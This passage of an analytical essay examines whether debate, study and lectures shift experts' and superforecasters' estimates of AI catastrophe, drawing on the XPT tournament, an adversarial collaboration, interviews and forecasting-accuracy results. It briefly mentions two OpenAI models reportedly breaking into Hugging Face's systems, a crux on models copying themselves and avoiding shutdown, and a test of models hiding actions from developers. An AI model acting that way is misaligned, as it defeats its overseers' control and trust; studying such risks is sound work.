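Carlier and colleagues found in 2020 that 69% of their respondents had, since their first year in the field, lowered their estimate of the probability that a single hostile system would take over the world. Respondents seem to have become less worried about this scenario as they learned more. But the result relies on their memories of their earlier views, and the researchers suggest that respondents may simply have come to expect other catastrophes to happen first. If their overall estimates also fell, the safety specialists of 2020 had been even more worried when they started than they were after years of work.

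## Whether hearing the arguments changes people's estimates

If alignment researchers are worried because they found the arguments convincing, other people who consider those arguments carefully should become more worried too. In Field's experiment, reading for a few minutes made no clear difference to the experts, but that is very little exposure to the arguments. In two projects, the Forecasting Research Institute paid sceptical and worried people to debate for weeks or months. The sceptics' estimates hardly changed, and most of the change, in percentage points, came from worried people lowering theirs.

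### Four months of paid debate

The XPT, the institute's persuasion tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them specialists and the rest superforecasters. Of the specialists, 32 worked on AI, 12 each on biological and nuclear risks, 9 on climate change, and 15 on long-run risks to humanity in general. Everyone estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war and other threats would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as how much the most expensive AI training experiment would cost.

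Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that each group had to deal with the other's reasons. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

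Few people would be motivated by a prize for accurate forecasts about 2100, because they would be very old by the time they could collect it. The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. On the long-run questions, participants earned nothing for their own estimates, but could earn a bonus for predicting what superforecasters and specialists would say. The organisers also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations most useful. Participants therefore had a financial reason to explain themselves well, but no direct one to reconsider their own estimate of extinction by 2100.

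The table shows median estimates at the end of the tournament. The 2.13% figure comes from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and the others come from Karger's interview.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists in that subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI (at least 10% of people killed within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
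| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About 0.004% |

AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Nuclear specialists thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as superforecasters did, so the gap on AI may reflect a general difference between specialists and generalists more than anything specific to AI. But the groups agreed almost exactly on risks such as asteroids, which forecasters can estimate from the historical record.

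Members of the public, who had presumably thought least about the subject, put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, closer to the specialists' estimate than to the superforecasters'. But their answers depended heavily on how the team asked the question, so they are a weak benchmark.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Temperament, or a general belief that civilisation is fragile, could explain this. But Karger points out that someone who expects AI to help people build biological weapons should give high estimates for both AI and pandemics. The correlation fits either explanation, but it makes it harder to attribute all of the worry about AI to knowledge of AI.

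### Who moved

In their first, private forecasts, AI specialists gave a median 6% chance of extinction from AI, and superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the specialists' median was still around eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, call this "minimal convergence" and find it puzzling because participants exchanged millions of words and had a reason to persuade one another.

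Contact with the specialists did not raise the superforecasters' median, which fell slightly. The specialists' median halved, but Karger is cautious about crediting the superforecasters' objections. The fall was statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they were not, because the forecasters argued in teams. AI safety was also getting more attention in the news, which may have reassured some of the specialists.

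Dropout from the tournament could have had a similar effect. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Suppose nine AI specialists put the risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 6%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. If the four most worried drop out, the median falls from 6% to 3% even though nobody has changed their mind. Karger agrees that the uneven dropout was a big problem for measuring changes of mind, though he suspects that those who left would not have changed their estimates much anyway.

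The debate also tested the arguments less well than its four-month length suggests. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of exchange, a specialist based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion went no further. Participants had to divide their attention between AI, pandemics, nuclear war and dozens of short-run questions. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting so long for feedback that they had forgotten the details. Another said they had never seen a comment thread change anyone's mind the way a good conversation can.

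The XPT is decent evidence that written debate between strangers doesn't make superforecasters more worried about AI. It is weaker evidence about whether they would become more worried if they spent all four months on AI alone.

### How the specialists were recruited

The organisers contacted groups working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and research assistants screened them for expertise using their publications and work history. Some of the specialists chosen were well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, and others were graduate students or think-tank staff. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the specialists had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk,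 compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

These figures cover specialists of all kinds, so the share of AI specialists with ties to effective altruism could be higher or lower. Still, the XPT's specialists probably had much closer ties to the movement than the typical author at an AI conference, and many may have heard the case for AI risk from the same people. Their higher estimates could reflect this shared exposure as easily as a better understanding of AI. Karger calls the XPT's specialists a convenience sample and would have preferred to draw them at random from a defined list, as Grace and colleagues did.

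Self-selection may have affected both sides. Karger suspects that some of the most worried specialists were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the specialists were wrong. If many others felt the same way, the typical superforecaster is even less worried than the tournament suggests. Those who did take part would also have been the most open to persuasion, which makes it more striking that they did not change their estimates.

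### Predicting what other people think

The XPT offered a bonus for predicting other people's forecasts, and the participants who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues add that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was.

One could read this as a sign that the less worried participants had better judgment. Karger's team has some evidence for a link of that kind. It divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them questions that would soon have answers. One group just made forecasts, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for matching superforecasters' forecasts, which they could not see. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. Trying to predict what good forecasters would say therefore seems to be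 a reasonable way to forecast, at least about the near future.

But the XPT result could have a more mundane explanation. Suppose the typical estimate in a group is 1% and all its members assume that other people think as they do. Someone at 2% misjudges the others by one percentage point, and someone at 20% misjudges them by nineteen. Both make the same mistake, but the more worried person's error is much larger because she holds the minority view. In a group where most people put the risk at 20%, the sceptics would have looked like the poor judges. The finding mildly favours the sceptics, and would favour them more if those who predicted others well also turned out to predict AI well. As the questions about 2030 resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risk (*What did forecasters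 get right and wrong*).

Karger and colleagues suggest that estimates didn't converge because people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't be embarrassed by being proved wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also fit believers expecting AI's effects to grow exponentially, since an exponential curve looks nearly flat at first, as Karger observed in his interview.

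### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

Critics of the XPT said participants had covered too many subjects to engage properly with any of them. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project on AI alone, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to establish exactly where and why they disagree.

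The organisers chose 22 people for their opposing views. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had given very low estimates in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and met on video calls, some of which included outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

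Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the news apparently influenced them more than the sceptics did.

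Measuring changes in percentage points can make sceptics seem less responsive to arguments than they are. An argument that tripled the odds of catastrophe would move someone from 25% to 50%, but someone at 0.1% only to 0.3%. Measured in odds, the sceptics' median rose by about a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, so the two groups moved by similar amounts. Both changes were tiny compared with the initial disagreement, when the concerned group's median was 250 times as high as the sceptics'.

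The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

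That sounds hopeless, but the 1.2 points are an average over the possible answers, and one particular answer can matter much more. The sceptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of METR reaching such a finding, and said that if it did, their estimates would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The institute gives another example of an informative question, for someone who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring result, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. Her expected estimate is

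(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) ≈ 25%,

the same as her present one. This has to be so, because anyone who expected the evidence to lower her estimate on average should lower it now. For a similar reason, the institute did not expect any one question to settle a large disagreement. If people agreed that such a question existed, they would probably disagree less already.

The sceptics are worth asking again now that two OpenAI models have broken into Hugging Face's systems. The incident does not satisfy the crux, since a model can break out of a test without being able to copy itself or resist being switched off. But the sceptics had said that demonstrations would move them more than theory, so if their estimates have not changed since 2023, it would be reasonable to ask what kind of demonstration they meant.

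The two sides were closer on what might happen eventually. The median estimate for the institute's broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. But the concerned group expected that by 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Some sceptics also found their own estimates alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

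The remaining disagreement seemed to be more about how to reason about the unknown. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, where differences in the probability given to each step compound. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, someone who gives each a 76% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 25% overall, while someone who gives each a 25% chance arrives at about 0.1%.

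Another good crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence, rather than simply follow their peers. Either way, participants expected to rely partly on other people's judgment, so agreement within each group is weaker evidence.

### Interviews and a public lecture

The participants in both projects had volunteered to argue about catastrophe. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, wanted to know how ordinary AI researchers would respond, and interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022 about the risks of current and future systems (Gates 2022, *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*). Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. *“AI Risk Discussions” website*,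 a post announcing the analysis, explains that the interviews focused on how researchers responded to arguments for potential risk from advanced systems.

The invitation offered payment and mentioned AI's benefits and risks but not AI safety, so it was probably less likely to attract only people who were already worried. But few people replied, and Gates acknowledged that this skewed the sample towards friendlier researchers. People who agree to talk to a stranger for an hour may also be more polite about the stranger's arguments than their colleagues.

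The interviews are most useful for finding out why people resist the arguments. If a researcher hears the case for AI risk and still puts the danger at 1%, readers need the transcript to tell whether she has spotted a flaw or is repeating an objection that alignment researchers answered years ago. Of the researchers interviewed, 83 agreed to let Gates publish their transcripts anonymously. A panel of sceptical and worried specialists could read the objections without knowing who made them and judge how many had a good published answer. If most did, that would support the view that researchers are unworried because they don't know the literature.

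A more recent study found that estimates did rise after people heard the arguments. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physics teacher Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

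| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with people's estimates. This counts against the explanation that the talk moved newcomers more because everyone else had already heard the arguments. If that were the reason, people who had already heard a great deal should have arrived more worried than the newcomers.

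The effect of such a talk may wear off within weeks. The newcomers may also have been unusually worried to begin with, since people who know little about AI and are calm about it rarely attend a lecture on extinction. The groups were also small. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 28 points, the difference between the averages of 15 newcomers and 32 well-informed people would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a true gap of 12 points could easily have gone undetected.

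Kestin and Soares had no control group, and they acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, even anonymously. They also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people impressed by new arguments might have underestimated how much they had known before. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of genuine learning, but a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident without teaching them much.

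### Why people might not move

The sceptics remained unworried after studying the arguments for high risk, as we would expect of intelligent people if those arguments are weak. They had not simply misunderstood the concerned group's case, since they could summarise it well both during the project and in later surveys. But the concerned participants also understood the sceptics' case and mostly kept their own view, so by the same reasoning the sceptics' arguments were weak too. Superforecasters' records are a reason to give their judgement more weight, but those records cover short-range questions, where assuming that the world will go on much as before is usually right.

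The sceptics may also have lacked the background to appreciate the arguments, since nine of the 11 were generalist forecasters. A person can accurately repeat an argument about self-preservation without having any intuition for how training shapes a model's behaviour. Yet the XPT's AI specialists, who presumably had that background, gave a final estimate of 3%, much closer in percentage points to the sceptics' estimate than to the concerned group's 20%. Technical knowledge may explain some of the gap, but it can't be enough on its own to produce the highest estimates.

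A few weeks may be too short to change people's estimates. Eighty hours is two weeks of full-time work, and people seldom give up a view of how the world works that quickly. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought the two sides together. That is true, but nobody has tried it, and alignment researchers spend well over 1,000 hours a year on their subject.

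Telling these explanations apart would require following people for years, starting before they choose a specialism. A research group could ask several thousand new doctoral students in machine learning for a risk estimate, test how well they understand the arguments on both sides, and repeat both steps every year, including with students who leave the field. If the estimates of those who went into alignment started at 5%, like everyone else's, and rose slowly over three or four years, the failure of short debates to persuade anyone would matter much less. If estimates rose mainly among students who had first gained a good understanding of how models learn, lack of background would be the more likely obstacle to persuasion. If the students who best understood both sides were no more worried than the rest after several years, that would count against the arguments.

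People choose what they read and whom they work with, which makes it hard to tell whether studying AI safety changes their estimates. Popular AI safety courses could help by filling some of their places by lottery. Suppose 400 qualified people apply for 200 places, and three years later the average estimate of AI catastrophe is 20% among those who got in and 15% among those who didn't. Because chance decided who got in, the course and whatever it led to probably caused most of the five-point difference, provided that nearly everyone answers the later survey. The effect of studying the subject could be larger, because some of those who missed out would have learned the same material elsewhere.

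## Whether specialists forecast AI progress better

If AI specialists give higher risk estimates because they understand AI better, they should also be better at predicting what AI systems will soon be able to do. So far they have predicted this somewhat better than superforecasters, though both groups expected too little progress. But in the one tournament that allows a comparison, the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about catastrophe as the rest.

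### The tournament's first results

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions from the 2022 XPT that had resolved by the middle of the year. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 such questions, on subjects including nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. Another 134 were still open.

The institute found that specialists answering questions in their own subject were about as accurate as superforecasters. The largest gap in accuracy between any two groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

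The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows how likely each group thought the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| What AI systems achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
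| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI's abilities, superforecasters more so, but their caution made them more accurate on other topics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Assuming in 2022 that little would change would have produced accurate forecasts on most topics, though not on language models, where it would have been badly wrong.

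The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from specialists and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever field they know, and AI happened to be the field that progressed fast. If so, their better forecasts on AI would be due less to understanding than the table suggests.

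Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. For predicting how fast AI will advance, asking many informed people seems to matter more than which kind of expert one asks.

### Accuracy and worry

The institute also checked whether participants with better short-run scores gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a problem for the view that either the worried participants or the sceptics simply understood the world better.

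A modest link could still exist. Even with all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck also affects anyone's score on 38 questions, which makes a real link look weaker than it is. The scores also combine different subjects, so if the participants most worried about AI did well on the AI questions and badly on the hydrogen questions, the two effects could cancel out. Accuracy on AI questions alone would be a more relevant measure, but a much noisier one, because so few of them have resolved.

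### Other checks on AI forecasts

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress outside the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both predicted scores that were too low, and on tests such as MATH the actual scores were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible.

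Forecasters did better in a later survey on AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and for RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. The median was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Some respondents had stressed how hard Cybench was instead of extending the trend in its scores. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

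These forecasters may have learned from earlier surprises, but they also had an easier task. They were forecasting about a year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting up to three years ahead.

### A mathematical milestone

The 2023 ESPAI asked AI researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. About 250 people forecast each task. Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time and averaged the curves. Respondents expected the longest wait for a system that, given a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". The averaged curve for that task reached 50% after 27 years, in about 2050.

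The question's examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

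Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, instead of writing a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

The Riemann proof does not quite meet the survey's wording, because a person helped. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the survey required only that a leading laboratory could build, within a year, a system able to solve any one problem on such a list unaided. The milestone has almost certainly arrived by that standard. Even if it took until 2030, the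 forecast would be 20 years too late.

A forecast of 2050 still leaves some chance of 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply about 7% within three, so a few of the 39 tasks should be achieved surprisingly early. The forecasts are harder to excuse when compared with each other. Respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house ten years before they could solve such a mathematical problem. They also gave even odds that HLMI would exist by 2047, three years before their forecast for the mathematics, although a machine that does every task better than people would have to be able to do the mathematics too.

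Earlier rounds of the survey have a mixed record. Levermore (2023) checked 32 tasks from the 2016 round and judged that 10 had become feasible within about five and a half years. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a version of the same analysis, thought the experts had done acceptably in that round, perhaps by luck. The commenter was much more critical of the 2022 round, in which researchers estimated that AI was about five years from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and at least one that AI could already do.

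ESPAI had no comparison group of generalists, so it can't show whether anyone else would have forecast the mathematics milestone better. An analyst could still use the public answers to check whether the respondents who expected the milestone soonest were also the most worried. A sample of about 250 people would probably be large enough to detect a correlation of around 0.18. But this would test forecasts of only one event, and it would favour anyone who expects everything to happen soon.

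### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. All groups on the panel answer the same questions, which makes their forecasts easier to compare. *Wave 2* (2025), the institute's report on the second round, covers forecasts from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists, 97 policy researchers, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

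The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between experts and superforecasters in the first three rounds. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress, as in the XPT. The four professions did not differ systematically. If technical knowledge of AI strongly shaped expectations, computer scientists should have stood apart from economists. Perhaps the economists on the panel know AI unusually well, or everyone relies on the same published trends.

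Disagreement between individuals was much larger. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's uncertainty. They also report that the vast majority of forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent.

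The second round also asked about the Millennium Prize problems, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Since that wording allows for human help, this has undoubtedly happened, and it took about a year. With an equal chance every year, 60% over 15 years implies only about 6% for the first. The experts' forecast was still too slow, though much closer than that of ESPAI's respondents, as expected given that the experts answered two years later and about an easier milestone.

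This result fits the company leaders' expectations better than the panel's, at least on mathematics. Mathematics may be a special case, because a program such as Lean can immediately check whether an AI system's proof works. No program can check a business plan or a medical diagnosis that way, so progress in those areas could be slower.

### How far the evidence reaches

The AI results are weaker evidence for the specialists than they look. The specialists gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the ratios for MMLU, MATH and QuALITY were 3.5, 2.3 and 2.2. If these were four independent tests, an outsider who started with no opinion about which group understands AI better should multiply the ratios and favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended on language models improving quickly between 2022 and 2025. If they amount to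 a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1. The Millennium Prize results are probably a continuation of the same surprise.

Someone who predicts AI's capabilities well can also be bad at predicting its effects on people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises earlier research as showing that subject experts are often poor forecasters even in their own area, and that a superforecaster's skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. This weakens the case for trusting either group's estimates of catastrophe because of its record on other questions, whether that is specialists' better record on AI progress or superforecasters' record on elections.

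A surprise about capabilities may change a risk estimate very little. Suppose a sceptic gives advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, so her overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.4%. If the recent results persuade her that advanced AI is 90% likely to arrive, her estimate rises to 0.9%. Someone who agrees with her about the 90% but thinks advanced AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would estimate 18%. Almost all of their disagreement is about whether people could control such systems, which mathematics competitions don't test.

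The best reply is Goldman's point that experts' track records may be the strongest evidence outsiders have about them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concedes that long-range questions remain an open problem, but recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate scores for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These scores would matter most for people whose risk estimates depend on the pace of progress. If a sceptic thinks the danger is remote because AI is about to stall, her low estimate deserves less weight if that prediction keeps failing. An AI winning a gold medal would not count against the low estimate of a sceptic who expects both rapid progress and good safeguards.

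More results are coming. One XPT question, which resolves by 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists thought this 9% likely and superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also describes a plan to examine what LEAP's most accurate forecasters believe about other topics, which could eventually include risk.

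Neither the XPT nor LEAP groups alignment researchers separately from capabilities researchers, though comparing the two matters most for judging whether safety specialists know something others don't. A tournament could recruit 100 of each and ask them to forecast how AI systems will behave as well as what they will be able to do. Before a new model came out, for example, participants could estimate the chance that outside testers would catch it hiding its actions from its developers, or that a particular kind of safety training would prevent this. Alignment researchers' higher estimates of catastrophe would deserve more weight if they predicted such results better than equally skilled engineers over several years and several companies' models, and less weight if they kept predicting misbehaviour that testers looked for and did not find.

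## Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive

The XPT's AI specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did and gave higher estimates of catastrophe. The difference in expected progress could by itself produce the difference in risk estimates. Someone who learns how quickly models are improving may expect advanced AI sooner, and her estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 will then rise even if she thinks such systems are no more dangerous than before.

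### Two ways to disagree by the same amount

An estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the chance that advanced AI arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. Groups can therefore report the same estimate even if they disagree about these two factors.

| Invented group | Advanced AI arrives by 2100 | Catastrophe, given arrival | Overall estimate |
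|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| C | 60% | 15% | 9% |
| D | 60% | 5% | 3% |

A survey that asked only for the overall estimate could not distinguish A and B's disagreement from C and D's. Once advanced AI existed, A and B would agree, but C and D would still disagree about whether people could control it.

The two factors are partly linked, because an earlier arrival leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen before the deadline. If advanced AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe in each year after it arrives, the total risk by 2100 is about 45% for arrival in 2040 and about 10% for arrival in 2090. Early arrival also gives safety researchers less time to prepare, which could raise the risk in each year.

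### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose an engineer spends a year studying AI. Beforehand, she thinks advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, so her overall estimate of catastrophe is 3%. Afterwards, she puts those chances at 90% and 20%, so her overall estimate is 18%. If nothing else changed her mind, her studies raised her overall estimate by 15 percentage points.

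Statisticians would call her belief about when advanced AI will arrive a mediator, because her studies affect her estimate partly through it. If her studies had changed only her view of timing, her estimate would have risen from 3% to 9%. This 6-point rise is the indirect effect. If her view of timing had stayed fixed, her estimate would have risen from 3% to 6%, and this 3-point rise is the direct effect. Together they account for 9 of the 15 points by which her estimate rose. The other 6 appear only when both beliefs change, so an analyst could credit timing with either 6 points or 12.

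Using ratios avoids this ambiguity. Her arrival estimate tripled and her conditional estimate doubled, so her overall estimate is six times as high. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the change in her arrival estimate accounts for log 3 / log 6, or 61%, of the increase.

This calculation works because the example specifies what caused what. In a survey, an analyst would usually check whether the correlation between study and risk estimates shrinks after adjusting for expected arrival dates. If it does, study may affect risk estimates by changing when people expect advanced AI. But worry might instead change views of timing, as when a frightening lecture leads someone to read forecasts of AI progress and then expect AI sooner. A third factor could also affect both beliefs. Someone who thinks intelligence depends mainly on computing power may expect advanced AI soon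 and also expect it to outgrow human control quickly.

Surveying people repeatedly would help show which belief changed first, though something else could still change one before the other. Even assigning places on a course by lottery would show only the course's total effect. To isolate the effect of beliefs about timing, researchers could randomly choose some people to read evidence about the speed of progress but not about danger, then ask everyone for both factors and an overall estimate.

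### What the XPT's forecasters thought about arrival

XPT participants made enough separate forecasts to allow a rough version of this calculation. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports median arrival dates for "advanced AI" of 2046 among AI specialists and 2060 among superforecasters, though only nine AI specialists gave a date. "Advanced AI" here meant a single system that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews and learn a particular Atari game quickly.

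After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI specialists answered a follow-up survey about AGI, defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world just as profoundly as that would. They also estimated the risk of extinction assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares their answers with their tournament estimates.

| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
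|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Product of the two | 0.13% | 1.2% | 9.2 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |

On the logarithmic scale, timing accounts for about a fifth of the gap between the two products. If the superforecasters had adopted only the specialists' view of timing, their product would have risen from 0.13% to 0.2%. If they had adopted only the specialists' view of the danger, it would have risen to 0.78%.

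These are medians from small groups, and multiplying two medians may not give the median of each person's product. The follow-up question also covered extinction from any cause, not just AI. People answered it between November 2022 and February 2023, when many had just seen ChatGPT, but made their tournament forecasts in October or earlier. Still, the ratio of the products is close to the ratio of the overall estimates, which suggests that the calculation is not wildly wrong.

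Timing plays a larger role when a different milestone is used. The same survey included questions about "transformative AI", defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The specialists put the chance of this by 2070 at 15%, and the superforecasters put it at 3.8%. Their estimates of the chance of extinction if it happened were 3% and 1%. By these figures, timing accounts for just over half of the gap. But the specialists gave only a 5% chance of such growth by 2100, which contradicts their 15% by 2070. Multiplying each group's two estimates also gives less than a quarter of its overall estimate, so most of the risk they had in mind did not depend on this milestone. For these reasons, the calculation with AGI seems more trustworthy.

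Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive should affect extinction estimates more for nearer deadlines. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, and the five specialists who answered gave 46%. For 2100, the figures were about 75% and 87%. The specialists' estimate was 2.2 times the superforecasters' for 2050 but only 1.2 times for 2100. These differences are far too small to explain the gap in extinction estimates, which was about 37-fold for 2050 and eightfold for 2100.

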